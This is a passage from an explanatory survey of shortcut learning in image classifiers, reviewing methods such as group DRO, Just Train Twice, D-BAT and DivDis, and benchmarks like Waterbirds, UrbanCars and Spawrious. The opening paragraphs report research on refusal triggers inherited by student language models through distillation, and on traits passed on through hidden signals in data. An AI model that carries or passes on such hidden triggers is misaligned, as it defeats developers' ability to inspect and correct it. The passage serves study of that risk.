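When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students hardly needed a teacher. The Qwen student did need one, but it did not simply copy its teacher's mechanism. The teacher refused 99% of requests ending in any of the other strings, while the student refused 44% of them. When the trigger's position was random, the teacher made a clear difference for the Llama and Gemma students.

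The distillation data also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request refused 44% to 89% of requests that had it in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14%. When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts from the distillation data, selectivity fell to within 0.004 of zero in every model family.

However, removing a cue from the distillation data may not always stop the student from inheriting it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on number sequences generated by a teacher that favoured owls, and the student came to favour owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this mainly to the student learning a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that reproduces the teacher's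 bias. The effect occurs primarily when both models start from the same weights, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The students in Sumit and colleagues' experiment did not share their teachers' base models, so their result does not rule out hidden transfer between models that do. But a rule that depends on a cue in the input is more complex than a general preference for owls, and the owl experiment does not show that such a rule would also pass through unrelated data.

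## Which training methods reduce reliance on a cue?

If two attributes agree in every training example, those examples alone cannot determine which one the developer intended the network to use. Every method that reduces reliance on a cue therefore uses extra information or an assumption. Some methods need labels for the cue, some need images from the setting where the model will be used, and some assume that the attribute a network learns first is the wrong one. Many of these methods raise accuracy on images where a known cue points to the wrong label, but a method aimed at one cue can make a network rely more on another.

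### Why the training data cannot settle the question

Suppose two developers have identical copies of a Dominoes dataset in which every car appears with a 0 and every truck with a 1. One wants to recognise vehicles and the other wants to recognise digits. A training method that uses only these images and labels will give both the same model. When that model classifies a truck with a 0, its answer will be right for exactly one developer, so a method that helps one of them on such images harms the other.

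More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a held-back test set. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, express this by defining the set of all models whose expected loss L on the training distribution is at most some small number ε:

F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε}

Any two models in this set make nearly the same predictions on data from that distribution, so the developer can't use such data to choose between them. Changing the optimiser may lead training to a different model in the set, but not necessarily to the one the developer wants. Connectivity-based fine-tuning and deep feature reweighting avoid this problem by using clean or group-balanced images that the developer supplies.

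If 5% of the images have the wrong digit, only the vehicle still predicts every label. A network can memorise these exceptions, however, so many methods try to give them more weight in training.

### Using group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires labels for both the class and the cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

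minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Sagawa and colleagues do this without training on only one group at a time. They give each group a weight w_g, and at each step they change the weights according to the rule

w_g ← w_g · exp(η · loss_g)

and rescale them to add up to 1. The network then takes a step to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses. The table shows one update of the weights on Waterbirds, starting from 0.25 for every group. The losses are invented, and the step size η is 1, which is unrealistically large.

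| Group | Share of training images | Loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.2 | 0.13 |

Waterbirds on land now have about half of the total weight, whereas in ordinary training they would have 1.2%.

Group DRO works only while the minority groups still have a noticeable loss. A large network can memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land, which brings their loss close to zero and leaves the method nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. If C is 1, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land but only 0.02 for landbirds on land, so the smaller group keeps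 more weight.

Group DRO cannot help when the cue agrees with the label in every image, because the minority groups are empty and have no loss to reduce.

### Using a first model's mistakes

Labelling the cue in every image is expensive, and impossible if nobody has noticed the cue. Several methods instead treat the images that an ordinary network misclassifies as likely minority examples. The best known is Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified.

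In a Dominoes dataset with 10,000 images and a correlation strength of 95%, a network that uses only the digit misclassifies exactly the 500 exceptions. If training counts each of these 19 times, they have the same total weight as the other 9,500 images, and the digit no longer predicts the label.

Mistakes on real data are less informative because an image may be hard to classify or have the wrong label, and giving it more weight does no good. The method also assumes that the attribute the network learned first is the wrong one, so it would make the model worse if the developer wanted it to recognise digits. And if the correlation is perfect, a network that follows the cue makes no mistakes to give more weight to. Pagliardini and colleagues found that several earlier methods, including Just Train Twice, did no better than ordinary training in that case.

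Most of these methods still need some group labels, because developers use them to choose settings such as how much weight to give the mistakes. Ghaznavi and colleagues tried to remove this requirement too. Their method, EVaLS, refits only the last layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and split a set of held-out images into two halves.
2. In one half, select the k images of each class with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. The high-loss images come disproportionately from minority groups and the low-loss images from majority groups.
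3. Refit the last layer on the selected images.
4. Use the network's predictions to divide the other half into subsets in which the cue is likely to be more or less common. Choose k and the other settings by accuracy on the worst subset.

Using both the highest-loss and lowest-loss images matters because high-loss images alone might reverse the correlation. Ghaznavi and colleagues proved that a balanced selection exists if each group's scores are normally distributed and either the minority group's scores vary more than the majority's or the groups are far enough apart.

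Dominoes-CMF, a dataset introduced with EVaLS, has separate colour and style cues. When colour agreed with the label in 95% of images, deep feature reweighting had a worst-group accuracy 34.55 points lower with only the style labels than with labels for both cues. EVaLS received neither set of labels, yet it did better than reweighting with only the style labels and better than an EVaLS variant that used the style labels to choose its settings. This makes sense, because balancing the data by style leaves the colour cue intact, whereas a network's mistakes can reflect both cues.

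On photographs, EVaLS raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.4% to 85.3% on CelebA. The CelebA result is more convincing. The standard Waterbirds validation set has evenly mixed backgrounds, so refitting the last layer on it would weaken the cue even without careful selection of examples. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, since blond men are rare in it, as they are in the training set.

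### Editing features to fix hard examples

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also start from a trained network's mistakes, but they change the features used to refit its last layer. Their method, HSFM, freezes the rest of the network and computes the features H of a small, class-balanced set of training images. It also collects a hard set, the validation images in each class with the highest loss. It then alternates between two kinds of update:

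W′ = W − α · (gradient of the loss on H with respect to W)

H ← H − η · (gradient of the loss of W′ on the hard set with respect to H)

The first line trains the last layer's weights W on the current features, usually for 10 or 15 steps. The second line edits the features so that a layer trained on them does better on the hard set. When an image generator turned the edited features back into pictures, waterbirds on water had become waterbirds on land, so the method had in effect created minority examples.

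On their Dominoes dataset, where the digit agrees with the label in 90% of training images, the results were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.6% | 88.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| HSFM | 90.4% | 92.9% |

HSFM clearly improves on ordinary training, but its 0.4-point lead over deep feature reweighting is within the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that it refits the layer without group labels, although the researchers used them to choose settings.

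HSFM also depends on having many validation images in which the digit misleads. The digit misleads in half of the validation images but only a tenth of the training images, so a developer who drew both from the same source would have a much less useful hard set. The frozen network must also have already learned to recognize the object. In this experiment, it started from ImageNet weights and classified 78.6% of the worst group correctly before any repair, so the result doesn't show that HSFM would work on a network that doesn't use the photographs.

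### Training models to disagree

Training several networks is not enough to produce one that uses the object. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles, which combine networks trained from different random weights, still ignored the complex attributes. Lee and colleagues point out that every member of an ensemble has the same bias towards simple rules. Shah and colleagues also found that networks ignored the complex attributes after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs slightly altered to fool it.

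Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, forces the networks to differ. It needs unlabelled images in which the attributes occur in new combinations, such as trucks with 0s. After training one model, h₁, in the ordinary way, it trains another, h₂, to minimise

(loss of h₂ on the training data) + α · (average agreement on the unlabelled images)

For two classes, the agreement on an image is

−log(p₁(car) · p₂(truck) + p₁(truck) · p₂(car))

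where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ follows the digit and gives "car" a probability of 95% for a truck with a 0. If h₂ does the same, the agreement is 2.35. If h₂ instead gives "truck" 95%, it falls to 0.10. But h₂ must also label the training images correctly, and recognising the vehicle allows it to do both.

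The researchers proved this for a simplified case with two yes-or-no attributes that always agree in training. If h₁ uses only one of them and the unlabelled examples evenly cover all the combinations missing from training, the best h₂ uses only the other one.

Networks were trained on Dominoes images in which the digit always matched the label, then tested on images with random digits. The unlabelled images came either from the test distribution or from other object classes, such as frogs and cats joined to digits.

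| Object | Ordinary training | D-BAT, images like the test images | D-BAT, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

These are large gains on data on which group DRO and the methods based on mistakes fail. However, the score is for whichever of the two models had the higher validation accuracy. Images like those in the training set cannot show which model uses the vehicle, so choosing reliably requires at least a few labelled images in which the digit points to the wrong class.

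The 58.0% also shows how much the unlabelled images matter. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails if a network can tell the unlabelled images from the training images more easily than it can learn another attribute. A network could follow the digit on cars and trucks and reverse its answer whenever it detects a frog. It would then disagree with h₁ without learning to distinguish cars from trucks, which may partly explain the result.

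D-BAT also improved results on some ordinary data. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when D-BAT used unlabelled test images, and to 88.8% when it used unlabelled images from a different hospital. On Waterbirds the gain was smaller, from 86.0% to 88.7%.

DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, is designed to prevent a model from simply reversing another's answers. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and penalises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled images. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The table compares three possible rules for a new head when the existing head follows the digit and the unlabelled images have random digits.

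| New head's rule | Share of images where the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the digit | 0% | 0.69 |
| Opposite of the digit | 100% | 0.69 |
| Vehicle | 50% | 0 |

Rewarding disagreement between heads favours the opposite rule, while minimising mutual information favours the vehicle rule. An extra loss term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

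To choose a head, Lee and colleagues label the images on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keep the head that is right most often. If both heads followed their attributes perfectly, one label would be enough. If the better head is right on 75% of these images, one label identifies it 75% of the time and 15 labels about 98%. In tests with perfectly correlated cues, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. This seems an efficient way to determine which attribute is intended, provided that one of the heads has learned it.

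Teney and colleagues, who built the four-tile collages, trained models to differ without using disagreement on unlabelled images. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, the method places many classifiers on top of one fixed, pretrained network and compares their gradients. Each gradient measures how a classifier's output would change if the features changed slightly. Training pushes the gradients to be orthogonal, so that the classifiers respond to different features.

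Pagliardini and colleagues object that a classifier cannot use anything the fixed network has discarded, and note that D-BAT needs far fewer models. But D-BAT also needs suitable unlabelled images, and developers do not always know where a model will be used.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Most of these experiments contain only one cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested two together in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In their dataset, UrbanCars, the task is to tell "urban" car body types, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto an urban scene, such as an alley, or a country scene, such as a forest road, and added an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each independently match the label in 95% of training images, so both mislead in only 0.25% of them.

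The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when one or both cues mislead, compared with its accuracy on images distributed like the training data.

| Method | Cues labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
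| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Labelling only the background made group DRO rely less on the background but more than doubled the loss when the object misled. Labelling only the object had the reverse effect. This is expected because once the background stops being useful, the object still predicts 95% of the labels. Still, when both cues misled, accuracy rose from 28.4% with ordinary training to about 40% with group DRO using either set of labels.

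Methods based on mistakes had the same problem, and the result depended on when they recorded the mistakes. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the added object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 71%. With mistakes from the first pass, Just Train Twice lost 8.1 points when the background was misleading and 13.3 when the object was. With mistakes from the second pass, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points.

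Some general-purpose techniques also increased reliance on the cue. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, increased the loss caused by a misleading background from 15.3 to 45.0 points.

Ghaznavi and colleagues report that EVaLS reached 82.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars without group labels, compared with 73.1% for group DRO. However, if they used the standard split, EVaLS refitted its last layer on validation images in which neither cue predicts the label.

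### The carton watermark

Li and colleagues also found an accidental cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. No carton photographs in the validation set have the watermark. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those validation photographs, compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

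To test for the cue, the researchers created ImageNet-W by placing a transparent watermark reading "shortcut" in Chinese on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The rise is clearer evidence of a spurious mechanism than the fall, because partly covering a carton should otherwise make it harder to recognise. The fall probably has more than one cause, since the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. Many of the new mistakes may have occurred because the mark was unfamiliar.

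Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. Models trained on more data were generally less affected by the watermark, but all were affected to some degree. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions from the web, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points, while their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, one of their training collections, also contains watermarked cartons.

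Methods aimed at a single cue had mixed effects on ImageNet. Li and colleagues refitted ResNet-50's last layer on images with randomly added watermarks, which reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Altering the images' textures instead made the network rely less on texture, but increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points. They count this as another case of one cue replacing another, but the evidence is weak because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. Most of the other increases on ImageNet with ResNet-50 were also small. The UrbanCars results are much better evidence that one cue replaces another.

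Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as changed backgrounds or added watermarks. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on watermarks, texture and backgrounds together. It doesn't need labels for the cues in each image, but the developer must know every kind of cue in advance and be able to alter it.

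### A comparison on equal terms

Papers that introduce a method usually choose their own datasets, networks and rivals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied five methods to the same biased networks. Besides group DRO and deep feature reweighting, it tested three that use explanations of a network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
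- RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.
- CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers made the task deliberately difficult. Most of their nine datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight and two images in each minority group. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights. The cues included a watermark, a person's gender and the colour of tissue images from different hospitals. Averaging the published scores over the nine datasets gives:

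| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods helped on average, but none came close to solving the problem, and the ranking is not entirely fair. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information the others lacked. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped to invent CFKD. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, most of which the network had already memorised. On ovarian follicle images, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight, it raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, only slightly below CFKD's 83.9%. On one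 of the tissue datasets, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The study also tested group labels produced automatically by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions. This worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. It failed when the cue was gender, and in one watermark dataset only 20% of the images assigned to a minority group belonged there. The clusters sometimes reflected other incidental features of the data, such as black bars across some of the tissue images.

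### How much do group labels help with tuning?

Even methods that train without group labels often use them to choose settings, so their results depend on these labels more than they appear to. The reproducibility study shows that this tuning becomes unreliable when minority examples are scarce. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a dataset has two such groups, a model that guesses on them gets all four images right one time in sixteen, so a search through many settings is likely to find some that succeed by luck. On the follicle images, which had more minority examples, tuning still selected a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% when another would have scored 81.1%.

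The study did not measure how much of the published gains came from tuning with group labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues ran EVaLS both with and without group labels for choosing settings, so their results give a rough estimate for that method.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 85.3% |
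| UrbanCars | 83.5% | 82.1% |

The differences are small compared with the improvement over ordinary training, so little of EVaLS's gain comes from tuning with group labels. Other methods may depend more on such tuning. When Lee and colleagues chose all settings on Waterbirds without background labels, DivDis beat the earlier methods by more than 15% in worst-group accuracy. EVaLS's way of dividing the validation examples barely separated the groups in MultiNLI or in CivilComments, a collection of online comments, so Ghaznavi and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for both.

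## Do results on planted cues hold for real photographs?

Image classifiers also rely on accidental cues in real photographs, but they usually use the object as well. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on MNIST-CIFAR are an extreme case because they ignored the object. How much a network relies on a cue depends heavily on how much harder the object is to learn than the cue, and in Dominoes that difference is unusually large.

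### What Dominoes leaves out

The cue in a Dominoes image has its own half of the picture and is far easier to recognise than the object, and the experimenter knows what it is. The background in a photograph surrounds the object, varies from picture to picture and may be nearly as hard to recognise as the object, and perhaps nobody has noticed that it predicts the label.

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, tested how much the ease of learning a cue matters. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes and put each digit on a patch whose colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. They then varied the patch size. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

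| Coloured patch | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 90.4% |
| Small | 97.0% | 96.6% |

The correlation was equally strong in all three rows, yet the small patch did almost no harm. Varying the coloured pixels' position more also raised the score for ordinary training from 44.6% to 86.4%. Results from Dominoes, where the cue fills half the image, are therefore a poor guide to smaller or more variable cues, even when the correlation is equally strong.

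### Generated photographs of dogs

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis. The settings are desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. Each picture took three steps:

1. A program filled in a template with a breed, coat colour, pose, setting and time of day.
2. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated a picture from this description.
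3. A second model wrote a caption for the picture, and the program discarded the picture if the caption lacked a key word such as "dog".

In the "one-to-one" versions, each breed has its own usual setting. This is the hard version:

| Breed | Usual setting in training | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
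| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

In the two parts of the training data, each breed's usual setting appears in 97% and 87% of its images, and the rest show a beach. No training image shows a dog in another breed's usual setting, so the data resemble the Dominoes versions with missing cues. A model could identify the breed from the dog in beach images and from the setting in all others. It would then label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly.

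In the "many-to-many" versions, each pair of breeds shares two settings. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The setting narrows the choice to two breeds, and the model must use the dog to decide between them. The test swaps the two pairs of settings, so a model that narrows the choice this way would also score 0%.

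Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images that followed the same pattern as the training data. The table shows accuracy on the test images for ordinary training, group DRO, and CORAL, which makes a network's features more alike across the two parts of the training data.

| Version | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CORAL |
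|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 68.0% |

The mistakes show that the networks used the setting. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common error after ordinary training was to label a dachshund "labrador". The test dachshunds stood in snow, as the labradors had in training. But accuracy was far above 0%, so the networks also used the dogs' appearance. Pretraining probably helped, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog categories. The medium one-to-one version is harder to interpret. Its test corgis stand in snow, which appears in no training image, so some errors may come from the unfamiliar setting.

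*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) repeated the test with the same type of pretrained network. Ordinary training averaged 85% over the six versions, compared with 70% in the original paper, presumably because the training settings were different. On all three many-to-many versions, group DRO and deep feature reweighting had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. Neither method had any images that broke the link between the pairs of breeds and settings. Methods that depend on such exceptions also fail without them on Dominoes and Waterbirds.

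Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the exceptions by pasting dogs onto other backgrounds for training. People first roughly mark the dog in 400 images, and a small network learns from these to find it in the rest. On the medium many-to-many version, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 78.0%. The method needs no labels for individual settings, but the developer must know that the cue is in the background.

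They also built a many-to-many dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 51% to 81% on the dogs. How badly a network does therefore depends on how well it can already recognise the objects, as well as on how the labels and settings are linked.

Even a network with good features for the object can learn to rely on the setting. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of four large image models, using the breeds and settings of the hard one-to-one version of Spawrious. Test accuracy was 78.1% with DINO-v2, 50.4% with CLIP, 50.1% with EVA-02 and 35.8% with MoCo-v3. Yet Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP scored 91.9% on this version when it matched each picture to a breed's name, with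 no training on Spawrious. The two papers may have used different versions of CLIP, but the gap suggests that CLIP's features distinguish the breeds and that the trained classifier learned to rely on the setting. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network's features can contain information about the object even when its predictions rely on the cue.

### Sorting real photographs by background

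Joshi and colleagues also made SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of real photographs. They used CLIP to sort ImageNet pictures of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs by background. They chose images so that each class appeared on its usual background 20 times as often as on the other background. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way from random weights.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
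|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 10,000 | 78.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 500 | 33.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 500 | 12.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 10,000 | 86.3% |
| Small dogs indoors | 10,000 | 89.9% |
| Small dogs outdoors | 500 | 8.3% |
| Big dogs indoors | 500 | 10.2% |
| Big dogs outdoors | 10,000 | 78.9% |

With four classes, guessing would give 25% accuracy. Three of the four minority groups scored well below that, as one would expect if the network followed the background. So severe failures also occur with real photographs. However, the researchers selected the photographs to create a strong correlation, so the dataset doesn't show how often such correlations occur naturally. Sorting photographs by background is also weaker evidence than changing the background directly, because photographs of dogs indoors and outdoors may also differ in distance, pose and lighting.

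Repairs worked less well than on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 11.8%. Group DRO reached 36.7%, and deep feature reweighting reached 42.6%. The best method, which trained the network on equal numbers of randomly altered images from every group, reached 49.1%. The cue may not explain all the remaining errors, since each minority group has only 500 different photographs to learn from.

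The comparison with Waterbirds also depends on pretraining. When Joshi and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds from random weights, no method exceeded 52% worst-group accuracy, about the same as guessing between two classes. Much of the success of repairs on Waterbirds therefore comes from what the networks had already learned from ImageNet.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) edited real photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

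| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The effect of the background's category is the difference between the second and third rows, 6.0 points for one network and 14.3 for the other. Comparing the third row with the original photographs would exaggerate this effect, because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy even when the new background comes from the right category. Across all the networks tested, the effect was 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories. The researchers could not explain why the two training sets gave different results. Training on finer categories reduced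 the effect by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same kind did not noticeably change it.

Two of the paper's other figures are easy to misread. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network answer with the background's category. This is a worst case, because an object is included if even one of the available backgrounds has this effect. They also report that networks needed the background to correctly classify about 35% of the images. The 35% is the share of images that a network classified correctly at first but incorrectly after the object was moved to a random background, so it includes errors caused by the cutting and pasting.

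Training on random backgrounds worked, as it does for planted cues. It raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 points, and the network could then predict almost nothing from a background alone. It also reduced accuracy on the original photographs, as last-layer retraining did on Waterbirds.

The networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds generally reduced their accuracy less. These models are old, and the most accurate one scored 80% on ImageNet, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

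### Feeders without hummingbirds

All these experiments began with a cue that the researchers already suspected. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for cues that nobody had planted. For each class, they found the directions in which a network's features varied most among the training images, weighting each feature by its effect on the class's score. This splits the score for class k into separate contributions:

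fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + a constant

For each contribution, the researchers started with a plain grey picture and altered it to increase that contribution strongly. If the picture for a "hummingbird" contribution showed a feeder and no bird, the feeder was probably a cue. They used a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. One person examined ten contributions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues remained, in 230 classes.

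To confirm some of these cues, the researchers looked for real, unedited photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks all labelled feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They even labelled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

A feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, but feeders of this kind appear only with hummingbirds in the training set. Like the garments in Lubana and colleagues' Dominoes, the feeder is missing from many images but perfectly reliable when it appears. The ordinary test set contains few or no feeders without birds, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Unlike the networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR, these networks also recognise the object, and their main error is labelling images as hummingbirds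 when no hummingbird is present.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They scored models by AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives the class a higher probability for a test image of that class than for a photograph with only the cue.

| Model | Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
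| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Two billion web images, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

More training data reduced reliance on these cues but did not remove it. One reason for the reduction is that the larger ImageNet collection has a separate class for some of the cues, such as bird feeders. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The first model's score is especially low partly because the researchers used that model to help choose the photographs. These models also date from 2023 or earlier.

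The same analysis provides a simple repair, which subtracts any positive contribution a cue makes to the class's score. This raised the first model's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The larger models gained at most 0.025 in AUC.

### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

If results on planted cues carried over to photographs, a method that does well on one dataset should usually do well on another. Bell and colleagues found that this often isn't so. In their own tests of 22 methods, a different method came first on each of Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, NICO++ and ImageNetBG. They proposed that a useful benchmark should have three properties:

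- Ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as other benchmarks do when the cue causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the third property, Bell and colleagues measure that difficulty with their comparison of an ordinary model and one that gives small groups more weight:

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model)]

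K is high when discouraging a model from using the cue helps the worst-performing group. As intended, K rose when the researchers altered Waterbirds to strengthen the correlation or make the birds harder to see, and fell when they obscured the background. It was 2.39 for CelebA but only 0.18 for MetaShift, a collection of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

ImageNetBG, which consists of Xiao and colleagues' original photographs, had none of the three properties. This is consistent with their experiment. Backgrounds in unaltered photographs usually indicate the right answer, so networks can rely on them without doing badly on any group of those photographs.

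Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of eight datasets, this did better than the method with the best overall average, but never by more than 2.3 points. On MetaShift, it did 3.6 points worse. Calculating K also requires group labels, so this approach can't help with a cue nobody has noticed.

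Rankings are also unreliable because results for ordinary training, the usual baseline, vary so much. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's paper but 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). Joshi and colleagues obtained 65.7% to 80.1% with pretrained networks, depending on whether they altered the training images and stopped training early. A new method can therefore appear to gain more than ten points because its baseline was weak.

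Researchers still rely on the same few datasets. *SAGE* (2026) tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, two digit datasets and a dataset of skin-lesion images.

### Measuring a dataset without training a classifier

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, tried to predict reliance on a cue from the data alone. They measure the information about the label Y that is in the background B but not in the object F:

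Uni(Y : B | F) = the minimum over Q of I_Q(Y; B | F)

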